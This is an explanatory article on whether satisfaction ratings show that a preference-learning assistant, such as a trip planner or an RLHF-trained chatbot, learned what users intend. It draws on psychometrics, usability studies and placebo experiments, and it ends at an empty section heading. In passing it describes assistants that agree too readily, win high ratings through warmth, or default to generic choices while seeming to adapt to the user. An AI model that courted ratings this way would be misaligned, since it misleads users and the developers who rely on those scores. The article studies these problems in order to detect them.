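# Can user satisfaction scores show that a system learned the right objective?

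## What does it mean to learn the right objective, and what does a satisfaction score record?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their answers, choices or ratings. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down in advance. For example, no formula exists for a helpful reply or a well-planned holiday, but people can say which of two replies they prefer or whether a holiday suited them. Without a written goal, it is also hard to check what the system has learned, so developers often ask users how satisfied they were or how well they felt the system understood them.

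Suppose a traveller uses a trip-planning assistant to arrange a visit to her sister by train. The assistant asks her some questions, infers how much price, journey time and changes of train matter to her, and proposes trips. She books one, and the assistant's makers then ask her to rate it from 1 to 7. She gives it a 6.

Her *intended objective* is what she would want the assistant to pursue if she were well informed and had thought it through. The *learned objective* is what the assistant has come to pursue through its training and its questions to her. The *satisfaction score* is the 6, though the term also covers a thumbs up or down, or a choice of which assistant to keep using.

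### From questions to a learned objective

The assistant repeatedly asks, infers, acts and receives a rating. Designers differ on how it should ask. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on agents that question their users, instructs the agent in its travel task to ask first about the type of destination, then dates, then budget, then specific constraints. The flight assistant in *Value of Information* (2026) starts from the available options and asks one multiple-choice question about a preference that would help to decide among them. For example, it might ask the traveller whether she would pay €40 more to avoid two changes.

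The system then has to turn her answers into weights. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) described each flight by eight numbers, for features such as price and carrier, and each user by eight weights. A flight's value to the user is the sum of each feature times its weight. The user's wording is also evidence about the weights. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight", when that flight is also the expensive one, has revealed more about airlines than about money. The researchers tested the inferred weights on new sets of flights, and their model's accuracy was 12 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of models that used language only to identify the flight the user wanted. They could check the weights directly because they had assigned them to the participants who played the user, but a real traveller's weights aren't known in advance.

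Choices are evidence as well, provided that the assistant has a model of how people choose. The standard one for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each option a utility u, a number for how good the option is to this person, and sets the probability that she prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Suppose that each €10 of price lowers the traveller's utility by 0.2 points, each hour of travel by 0.6 and each change by 0.5. A slow trip that costs €80 and takes four hours with two changes scores −5.0. A direct trip that costs €120 and takes three hours scores −4.2. With a difference of 0.8, the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that she picks the fast trip. The other 31 percent allows for slips, moods and anything the three features miss. For choices among more than two options, travel researchers use a related model, the multinomial logit, which *Deep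 Choice Model Using Pointer Networks for Airline Itinerary Prediction* (2018) traces to the economist Daniel McFadden.

The assistant uses the formula in reverse to infer the weights from the traveller's choices. A thriftier traveller, who loses 0.4 points for every €10, 0.3 for every hour and 0.2 for every change, would pick the fast trip with a probability of only 0.29. If the assistant starts by treating the two sets of weights as equally likely, and the traveller picks the fast trip, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first set from 50 to 70 percent. A second choice with the same odds would raise it to 85 percent. The assistant then proposes the trip with the highest expected utility, given what it has inferred. The traveller's rating of the trip may go back into training, or it may only appear in an evaluation.

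Chatbot developers use the same formula on a larger scale. Nobody can list the features of a good reply as one can for a train journey, so developers train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how good a person would judge an output to be. It is usually a neural network. People called labelers compare replies to the same prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they ranked several replies by overall quality. Training then adjusts the network to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the labeler's choice. At a difference of 0.8, the penalty is 0.37 if the labeler chose the reply with the higher number and 1.17 if not. Once the reward model fits the comparisons, a second round of training adjusts the chatbot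 so that its replies score highly on it. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, points out that a single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labeler's psychology and the design of the labelling page. The comparisons are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. An early RLHF paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it. A good result from such an evaluation shows that the model fits those people's ratings, but not whether the ratings capture what matters.

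### What the user judges

Satisfaction scores come in several forms, and the form changes what the user has to judge. On a rating scale, she judges one thing by itself against her own standard, so her 6 may be another person's 5. What her score records depends largely on whether she is asked to rate the trip, the assistant or the whole experience. A thumbs up or down is the same kind of judgement with only two options.

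When a rater compares two outputs side by side, her private standard matters less. However, Bradley-Terry utilities have no zero point. Adding ten points to every output's utility would leave the predicted choices the same, so the winner may be excellent or only less bad than its rival. The scale also affects the rater's answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one, which forces the rater to favor one reply even when the two seem equal.

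Items such as "it understood me" come closest to a question about the learned objective, but the user cannot inspect that objective. She can answer only from the conversation and the proposals.

*RETAIL* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a study of travel planning in Chinese cities, compared plans that a system made with and without asking clarifying questions. With the questions, the score for "Implicit Need Alignment", which covers requirements that the user never stated, rose from 2.1 to 3.9 out of 5, and "Overall Satisfaction" rose from 3.1 to 4.2. The researchers defined the top of the satisfaction scale as "perfect alignment with both stated and unstated needs", so what looks like a rating of contentment also includes a judgment about the intended objective. The ratings came from five expert annotators who had worked on the dataset, not from travellers with a trip to take.

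Automatic checks on the plans also favored asking clarifying questions, but few plans passed them all. The checks covered matters such as realistic gaps between activities, the right type of hotel and the budget. About 1 percent of plans made with clarifying questions passed every check, and none made without them did. The plans made with questions did meet roughly four in five of the individual checks. Still, an average of 4.2 on a scale that ends in perfect alignment is hard to reconcile with plans that nearly always broke at least one requirement.

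### Three claims that one score can seem to support

A developer who reports an average satisfaction score of 6 out of 7 may want readers to conclude that users were pleased, that the output helped them, or that the system learned the intended objective. These claims need different evidence, because users can be pleased with output that doesn't help them, and a system can produce helpful output without having learned the intended objective.

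The traveller can be pleased with a trip that serves her badly. She rates the assistant on the evening she books, after a quick, friendly conversation in which it perhaps agreed with her a little too readily. Two weeks later she misses a connection because the trip allowed her six minutes to change trains. Or the journey goes smoothly, but the assistant never showed her a direct train at nearly the same price. Her 6 was sincere, but she gave it before she travelled and without seeing the alternatives.

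The trip can also serve her even though the assistant has learned nothing about her. If it proposes the cheapest trip to everybody, and she happens to want the cheapest trip, she gets what she would have chosen. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this. Its assistants recommended one of three flights in each of five rounds, and after each round learned which flight the user had picked. The simulated users covered 624 different sets of preferences, all equally common. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly improved from 58 percent correct recommendations after one round to 81 percent after five. The language model Gemma 2 9B, without special training for the task, got 37 percent correct after both the first and last rounds, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

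Then the researchers recruited 500 people to act as users. The same untrained models now did well after a single round but still did not improve in later rounds. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to most people wanting similar things, such as low prices, so that a guess about people in general is often right about a particular person. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a summary by two members of the team, likewise describes models that default to the cheapest option for everyone. The models in the human test date from 2024, and newer ones may adapt better, but the problem for evaluation does not depend on the model. Travellers with common tastes would have good reason to rate an assistant highly even if it was not learning, and only an unusual traveller, say one who pays extra to avoid stairs and platform changes because of a bad knee, would notice.

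*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), a later study of the flight task, distinguishes the option the assistant recommends, the rule it uses to choose that option based on its beliefs, and its beliefs about the user's preferences. The traveller sees and rates the recommendation. Different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation, so the assistant could have wrong beliefs about this particular traveller that have led to the same recommendation as the right ones on every trip so far.

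A system that has learned the right objective can also get a low score. An assistant may have her weights exactly right on a day when a strike has cancelled every good train, so it proposes the least bad trip and she gives it a 2.

It is also not always obvious what the learned objective should match. Qiu and colleagues asked their 500 participants to state their preferences before choosing flights, and the choices did not always match the stated preferences. Inattention explains some of the mismatches, but others may mean that a person had not thought about a trade-off until she saw it. This is why the definition of the intended objective refers to informed reflection, and why nobody can determine that objective just by looking at a form or a booking history.

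### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with tests of personality and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) starts with the simpler case of a test that only has to predict something observable, which researchers can check by computing the correlation. The trip planner's makers could likewise use the 1 to 7 score to predict who will renew a subscription, then check the predictions against renewal records. Saying that the score measures a quality nobody can observe directly adds an interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test that correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If a researcher says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others can reasonably reply that it may measure academic ambition, and ask for evidence that distinguishes the two.

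A measure has *construct validity* if it captures what its users say it captures. Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers must investigate construct validity wherever they have no fully adequate criterion to check the measure against, as with the traveller's intended objective. They also held that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A score of 6 can be good evidence that the traveller was pleased but poor evidence about the assistant's weights, so a study that validates the first inference has not validated the second.

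The analogy is limited because Cronbach and Meehl had in mind attributes of the person who takes the test. Here the traveller fills in the form, but the claim is about a machine, so her mood, manners and expectations become sources of error, though a psychologist might want to study them for their own sake.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. *Convergent validity* is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same thing. If the traveller gives a 6 today and a 6 tomorrow, the score is reliable, but both ratings come from the same method. Convergence would mean that the assistant is also better at predicting the held-out choices (decisions about trips it did not learn from) of travellers who give high scores. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, leaves this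 kind of work to future research. Its rubric rates how well a plan suits a traveller, but the paper notes that this is not a calibrated measure of tourist satisfaction. It proposes calibrating the rubric against post-trip surveys, stated preferences and records of real choices.

A measure also needs *discriminant validity*, which means it should stay the same when only something else changes. A simple experiment would be to make the trip planner's messages warmer without changing its questions, inferred weights or proposals. *Preference fit*, meaning how closely the output matches the intended objective apart from how pleasant the interaction was, would stay the same. If the satisfaction score rose, part of it would be a response to warmth.

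Campbell and Fiske's examples show how often ratings fail on this point. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings therefore probably reflected, in large part, a general impression of the child, which psychologists call a halo effect.

"It understood me" and "it was friendly" could be related in the same way. A high correlation between the two items would be ambiguous by itself, since assistants that understand people may really be friendlier. Campbell and Fiske's method for resolving this requires at least two traits and at least two ways of measuring each. For the trip planner, outside readers could judge friendliness from the transcripts, and held-out choices could measure preference fit. If scores on the "it understood me" item followed the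 readers' friendliness ratings more closely than they followed the held-out choices, the item would be a poor measure of what the assistant had learned.

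## When is a high satisfaction score good evidence?

There is still a good case for asking users, because the traveller knows things about her trip that nobody else can look up, such as how much a crowded platform bothers her and whether saving an hour is worth €40. A railway expert can check that the trains connect, but can't overrule her if she would rather read on a slow train than change twice. If the expert calls the trip a poor choice but she is still glad of it when fully informed, the expert has misjudged what she wants. On this view, the user is the authority on the intended objective, and a developer who sets her verdict aside has no better standard to replace it.

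Much of the research on preference learning deals with tasks of this kind. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) covers which articles people want to read, which strings look to them like email addresses, and when they think it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. None of these questions has a single correct answer that a model could have learned beforehand.

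Satisfaction also matters for its own sake. The international standard ISO 9241-11 treats it as one of three parts of usability, alongside effectiveness and efficiency, and Hornbæk and Law (2007) use the same division to organize their data in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, go further and hold that a model should be guided by good values that the people it affects also recognize and endorse.

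These arguments give the traveller authority over what she wants, but not over what the assistant has learned, which she still cannot inspect.

### Ratings in published studies

Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 interview people about their preferences for five minutes. Depending on the group, it asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's answers after reading their interview or paragraph. The yes-or-no interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in all three tasks, though the study was too small to establish the difference in the bread task.

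The evidence of learning therefore came from held-out choices. The researchers used ratings for other questions, such as "How mentally demanding was interacting with the chatbot?" and "How comprehensively do you feel the chatbot's questions characterized your preferences about the task?", both on a scale from 1 to 7. They asked about coverage again after participants had seen the new cases. Among people who had written a paragraph, the average rating of how well it covered their preferences fell from 5.3 to 3.9 in the article task and from 5.4 to 4.8 in the bread task. The second question was worded differently, which may explain some of the drop, but Li and colleagues conclude that people were overconfident about how fully they had described what they wanted. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. A traveller who rates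 her assistant at the end of the conversation also hasn't yet seen new cases that might show her what she left out.

Klingefjord and colleagues gave ratings a larger role. They recruited 500 Americans, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each of them about how ChatGPT should answer a contentious question, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot wrote what mattered to the participant on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Participants then voted on whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser, and the researchers used the votes to link the cards into a network called a moral graph. A follow-up survey included the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" The researchers report that 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process and 89 percent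 thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

These ratings are better evidence than most because participants could read the card, which described in plain words what the system had inferred about them, whereas the traveller never sees her assistant's weights. The researchers also ran two comparison groups of 300 people on a different platform, where participants submit and vote on short statements, and the moral graph did better on all the relevant questions. However, nobody had yet trained a model on the graph, so the ratings could not show what a model would learn from it.

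Even a readable card can leave something out. In an interview that Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce, a Christian participant received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She first replied "Yes exactly", on condition that the user was a Christian. When asked again, she said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. Her final answer was "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without adding the condition to the card. If she had then given a 5 out of 5, the score would not have shown that her approval was limited to Christian users, a condition she had raised in all three replies.

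### How closely satisfaction tracks performance

In a 2001 column reproduced on downes.ca, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen describes an analysis he published with Jonathan Levy in 1994. Across 113 comparisons between two interfaces for the same task, users' measured performance had a correlation of 0.44 with their stated preference, so either measure accounted for about a fifth (0.44 squared) of the variation in the other.

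Frøkjær and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2000. They found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in an experiment and a selection of conference papers, and recommended measuring each separately. Hornbæk and Law then requested the raw data behind 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.16 with effectiveness (measures such as error rates) and 0.20 with efficiency (mostly speed). Both correlations are small, but they were positive in more than 80 percent of the studies. In the studies that recorded both errors and preferences, users made errors about 13 percent of the time with the interface they preferred and 18 percent with the other.

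Six of the studies also asked participants how well they thought they had done. On average, these self-assessments correlated with actual effectiveness at 0.22, a value Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero. The correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, so people may judge their own success well in some settings and badly in others.

Sauro and Lewis (2009) replied in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* with data from 90 usability tests, mostly run by companies on products such as printers and accounting software. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.51 with task completion when users gave a rating right after each task, but only 0.24 when they gave one rating at the end of the test. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers averaged the data. When they averaged each person's task ratings over the session, as the final rating requires, the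 correlation was 0.42.

The type of task probably matters too. Most of the tasks Sauro and Lewis studied had a definite end, such as submitting an expense report, whereas Hornbæk and Law included work such as writing essays and drafting privacy rules. Users can often see whether an expense report has gone through. They have much less evidence for judging whether an assistant has learned how they weigh price against time, so a correlation of 0.5 is probably optimistic here. The traveller's single rating on the evening she books is also more like the final rating than the one after each task.

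### How much a score should change an evaluator's mind

A high score is evidence for the right objective only if it is more likely under the right objective than under a wrong one. Suppose an assistant with the right objective gets a high score, say a 6 or 7, from 80 percent of users. One kind of wrong assistant ignores what people tell it and gets a high score from only 20 percent. After one high score, an evaluator who had considered the two equally likely should be 80 percent confident that the objective is right.

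The more realistic rival is an assistant that is wrong but responsive. It asks sensible questions, remembers the answers and proposes decent trips, but it gives too little weight to changes of train. Suppose that 60 percent of users give it a high score. Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | high score) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

The evaluator's confidence has risen by only seven points. A low score would have lowered it further:

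P(right | low score) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.33.

The low score is stronger evidence because it is twice as likely under the wrong objective, while the high score is only a third more likely under the right one. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong. But low scores are stronger evidence only when raters are generous. If only 30 percent of users gave top marks to an assistant with the right objective and 10 percent to one with the wrong objective, a top mark would raise the evaluator's confidence in the right objective from 50 to 75 percent, and anything less would lower it only to 44.

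Real data from usability tests show the same asymmetry. Sauro's *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?* covers 19,576 task attempts that users rated straight afterwards. Users gave the highest possible rating after 27 percent of their successes and 14 percent of their failures. They gave the lowest after about 3 percent of successes and, as the other figures imply, about 25 percent of failures. If success and failure were equally likely beforehand, a top rating would raise the probability of success to 66 percent, and a bottom rating would lower it to about 10 percent.

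Sauro's figure for top ratings is more impressive, since 83 percent of the attempts that received one had succeeded. But users succeeded in 71 percent of all attempts, so a top rating should raise an evaluator's confidence that an attempt succeeded only from 71 to 83 percent. Sauro suggests that many of the satisfied users who failed did not know they had failed. If so, they honestly rated what they could see, as the traveller did when she gave a 6 before missing her connection.

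Developers often collect more ratings when the evidence is weak, but this helps only if the evaluator already knows how often users give high scores to assistants with the right and wrong objectives. If the right assistant gets high scores from 80 percent of users and the wrong one from 60 percent, then 100 independent ratings will usually show which one is being rated, because chance would typically move either percentage by only four or five points. Finding those percentages would require tests on assistants whose objectives are already known to be right or wrong, and few developers have such assistants.

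More ratings don't help at all if something other than the objective makes up the difference. Suppose that the wrong assistant's warm manner brings its share of high scores up to 80 percent. A high score is then equally likely from either assistant, and ten thousand of them leave the evaluator at 50 percent. For ratings on a scale, one can write each user's score as

score = f + b + e,

where f is the part that depends on preference fit, b is a bias that all users share, such as a response to warmth, and e is an individual error that averages zero. If individual errors typically amount to 1.2 points, the average of 100 scores will be off by about 0.12 points because of them, and the average of 10,000 scores by about 0.012. If b is half a point, it is still half a point in both averages. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of f + b, and its narrow margin of error may make the evaluator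 more confident than the evidence warrants.

Comparing two versions of a system can remove b when b is the same for both. Suppose two versions of the trip planner use the same messages and ask the same number of questions, and differ only in how they turn answers into weights. The response to warmth should then cancel out, so a higher average score for one version is a reason to think it fits users better. This fails if the versions also differ in manner, as they often will when one asks questions and the other does not.

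### Users without a settled preference

The calculation so far depends on the assumption that users have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which psychologists call a *constructed preference*. It contains some information about the person, but they might answer differently if the question were reworded or asked on another day.

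The paper looks for both in existing datasets of human ratings. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100, and some of the requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for such a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave a 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to a reworded version of it.

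In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same routine greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

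These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The classification is also partly circular. An inconsistent rating counted as a non-attitude if the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that all inconsistent ratings of generic content fell into that category.

Inconsistency among raters may not cancel out, even in a large sample. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. This does not show that the consistent annotators were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would lead to better reward models.

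The researchers also discuss the reply that preference models already allow for inconsistency. If someone picks the fast train in 75 percent of situations, Bradley-Terry treats this as a weak preference for it, which is a reasonable description. The researchers accept this for many constructed preferences, but point out that the model cannot distinguish a weak preference from an answer that reflects no preference or depends on the order of the options. Another reply is that the annotators were careless, but the inconsistencies also appeared among people who had passed attention checks. The researchers concede that ratings probably reflect stable preferences when one output is clearly better than the other.

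Some shifts in preference are also reasonable. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which researchers changed what participants believed about an AI agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences about its behavior changed too. They may still have had real preferences. A traveller might accept a six-minute connection only when she believes the assistant will rebook her if she misses it.

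Experiments on *choice blindness* raise a stronger doubt. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many explained a choice they had never made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Similarly, if a trip planner put the wrong trip in the traveller's basket, she might approve it and give sincere reasons.

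But the choice had no consequences, and the participants had no reason to suspect a trick. Someone who forgets which of two strangers' faces she preferred may still have preferred one when she chose, and she would be more likely to notice if she got a night bus instead of a direct train. The experiment is stronger evidence against people's explanations than against their choices. The result matters for satisfaction scores because, to rate an item such as "it understood me", a user has to compare a proposal with her own earlier wishes, which is the comparison the participants failed to make.

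Unsettled preferences are a problem for held-out choices too, since those also come from the user. An assistant's questions might create the preferences it later predicts. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the test answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no sign of it. But with about 20 to 30 people in each group, they could have missed small effects, or shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. Klingefjord and colleagues regard some change as a benefit, because participants reported leaving the interview with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. This view is consistent with defining the intended objective by informed reflection, provided the interview helped people reflect and did not just give them an attractive phrase to agree with.

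A developer can find some of the unsettled preferences by asking the same person again later, or in different words. This will not catch people who consistently interpret the question differently than the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, but their average score would mix two different qualities.

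## How much of a score comes from expectation and from wanting to please the researcher?

Part of the shared bias b may not depend on how the system behaves. The traveller may give her assistant a high score of 6 because its makers told her it would learn her tastes, so she expects a good result and sees one. Or she may notice faults but keep quiet about them and give the same score because the person asking for it seems to have built the assistant.

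### The helpful participant

Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for cues in a study that tell participants which answer the researchers hope for. The term comes from Martin Orne, whose best-known paper on it appeared in 1962. Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. In one attempt, the experimenter gave participants about 2,000 sheets of numbers to add up, took their watches and promised only to return eventually. They were still working five and a half hours later, when the experimenter gave up. In another version, participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They still went on for hours, and many had decided that it was a test of endurance.

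Orne concluded that people in an experiment look for its purpose and usually want it to succeed. They pick up cues from the instructions, the procedure, the experimenter's manner and rumors about the study. Corneille and Lush (2023), in *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article*, describe how such cues lead people to form beliefs that can alter a study's results. But knowing the hypothesis may not be enough. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, summarizes their framework as also requiring that participants be motivated to comply and have a strategy for doing so. Participants who want to please the researchers have an easy strategy on a satisfaction scale, which is to choose a higher number.

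Not all participants want to please the researcher. *Demand Characteristics in UX Research*, an article for designers, describes some who try to spoil the study and others who mainly worry about how their answers will make them look. For satisfaction scores, however, the main concern is that participants will rate too generously.

### A preference for the interviewer's phone

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this generosity by interviewing 450 men in Bangalore, India, for *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (2012). The men were 250 drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis) and 200 students at an elite scientific institute. An interviewer played a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She pointed to one phone and said that it used her new video player.

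In the first experiment, the two videos were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90 and halving its frame rate. The interviewer said the worse video was hers, except in a comparison group, where she claimed neither.

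The researchers also varied the interviewer. One was an Indian woman who had grown up in the neighborhood, and the other was a white foreigner who needed a translator to speak to the drivers. The drivers' answers are below, with 50 men in each row.

| Interviewer | Videos | Preferred her video | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with translator | Identical | 35 | 7 | 8 |
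| Local | Identical | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Foreign, with translator | Hers worse | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Local | Hers worse | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Claimed neither video | One worse | 4 (the worse video) | 38 | 8 |

The 27 to 19 majority for the worse video could be due to chance, but the rise from 4 to 27 is far too large for that. The foreign interviewer could learn very little about her video player from these answers. Of the drivers she interviewed, 70 percent preferred her video when it was as good as the other and 54 percent when it was plainly worse. If she had considered the two cases equally likely, one favorable answer would have raised her confidence that her player was as good only from 50 to 56 percent.

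The participants did not seem to be lying. One student who had watched two identical videos told the interviewer, "You are having a better frame rate", and said this reduced the blur. Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants believed the interviewer's player was better and found reasons to support that belief. The interviewer's script had already asked for an honest opinion, and if Dell and colleagues are right, such requests won't solve the problem.

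The drivers' results probably overstate the problem for most technology studies. The interviews lasted two or three minutes, nothing depended on the answer, and the foreign interviewer had a much higher social status than the drivers. The researchers could not separate the effect of her status from the effect of the translator's presence. The students were closer to the interviewers in status and familiar with technology, so they are a better guide to the usual participants. They still preferred the interviewer's phone by 49 to 25 when the videos were identical. When the foreign interviewer claimed the worse video, 10 of 50 students chose it, compared with 1 of 50 when she claimed neither.

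### Politeness to a computer

Even without an interviewer, people might be polite to a chatbot that asks for a rating, as Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) proposed in *Are people polite to computers?* People rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks than when a third party does. In the first study, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer, then evaluated it on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better ratings, and their answers varied less. A second study, with 30 people and computers that used a voice, had the same result.

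In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment using the published scripts. CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture and then gave a 12-question test. It told all participants that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the sessions from 1 to 9 on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair".

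In the original experiment, with ten people in each group, the average was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. In the replication, with 132 people, it was 5.7 on both. The replication is much stronger evidence, since an average from ten people can easily be far off. Heyselaar suggests that people treated computers socially when socially responsive machines were new and have since stopped.

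She also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers share data. The averages fit this explanation fairly well. Ratings given on the same computer hardly differed between the two studies, while ratings given on the other computer were more than a point higher in the replication. But the two studies drew participants from different countries and generations, so the comparison is weak.

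Neither study settles whether people are polite to chatbots, which use far more social cues than desktop computers did in the 1990s. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are a new technology. *One size fits all?*, a study of how considerately people treat robots, found that participants did not treat them as they treat other people. If a trip planner asks "How did I do?" in its own chat window, its developer could test for politeness directly by asking half of the travellers the same question on a separate survey page instead and comparing the average scores.

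### Systems that only pretend to adapt

Expectation can raise a score even when there is no researcher to please. Researchers test this with a *sham system*, which they describe as adapting to the user although it does not. Because the system has learned nothing about the user, any belief that it has adapted must come from something other than learning.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two such experiments online. Participants rearranged letters to form English words, with 45 seconds for each puzzle. The first experiment recruited 369 people and kept 255 for analysis, mainly after excluding those who had misunderstood the instructions. All of them solved the same 20 puzzles in random order, but they received one of three descriptions:

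- The control group learned that nothing would adjust the difficulty.
- The error group learned that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers.
- The webcam group learned that an AI would judge their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, then choose suitable puzzles. They could see their own camera picture during the task.

The error group had higher expectations of their own performance than the control group, and rated it more highly afterwards. The webcam group did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure. Both sham groups agreed more strongly than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.3 in the error group, 4.0 in the webcam group and 3.5 in the control group. The control group's average was near the middle of the scale even though they knew that nothing was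 adapting.

People also tended to perceive the kind of adaptation they had read about. On a separate scale from 5 to 35, the webcam group rated the system's adaptation to their stress 19.1 on average, compared with 15.1 in the control group and 16.6 in the error group. Kosch and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as one reason. When an easy puzzle happened to follow a mistake, someone in the error group could take it as proof that the system worked and overlook the hard puzzles that followed other mistakes.

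The control and error groups each solved 71 percent of the puzzles, the objective measure, and the webcam group solved 68 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups also reported similar workloads, which was another subjective measure.

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people and analyzed data from 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it, in varying order. This time the webcam description raised people's expectations and their later ratings of their performance. Before starting, they predicted that they would solve about 24 puzzles with the sham and 21 without it, but they solved about 24 in both cases. Reported workload again did not differ significantly.

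Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more help from the sham tended to do better with it. This may mean strong expectations help some people, but practice could also explain it, because half the participants used the sham in their second round, when they had more experience and good reason to expect a better result.

These experiments measured beliefs about performance and adaptation, not overall satisfaction. But ratings of adaptation are close to the item "it understood me", and here they rose in response to a description alone. Similar results exist for enjoyment. Kosch and colleagues cite work by Denisova and Cairns in which players found a game more immersive after being told that it adjusted its difficulty to their performance, although the game had not changed. Researchers have also given users settings that do nothing, which adds a feeling of control to the expectation.

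Few evaluations guard against this. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research for work on placebos and found only four studies that had compared a working system with a sham one.

### Random and generic output

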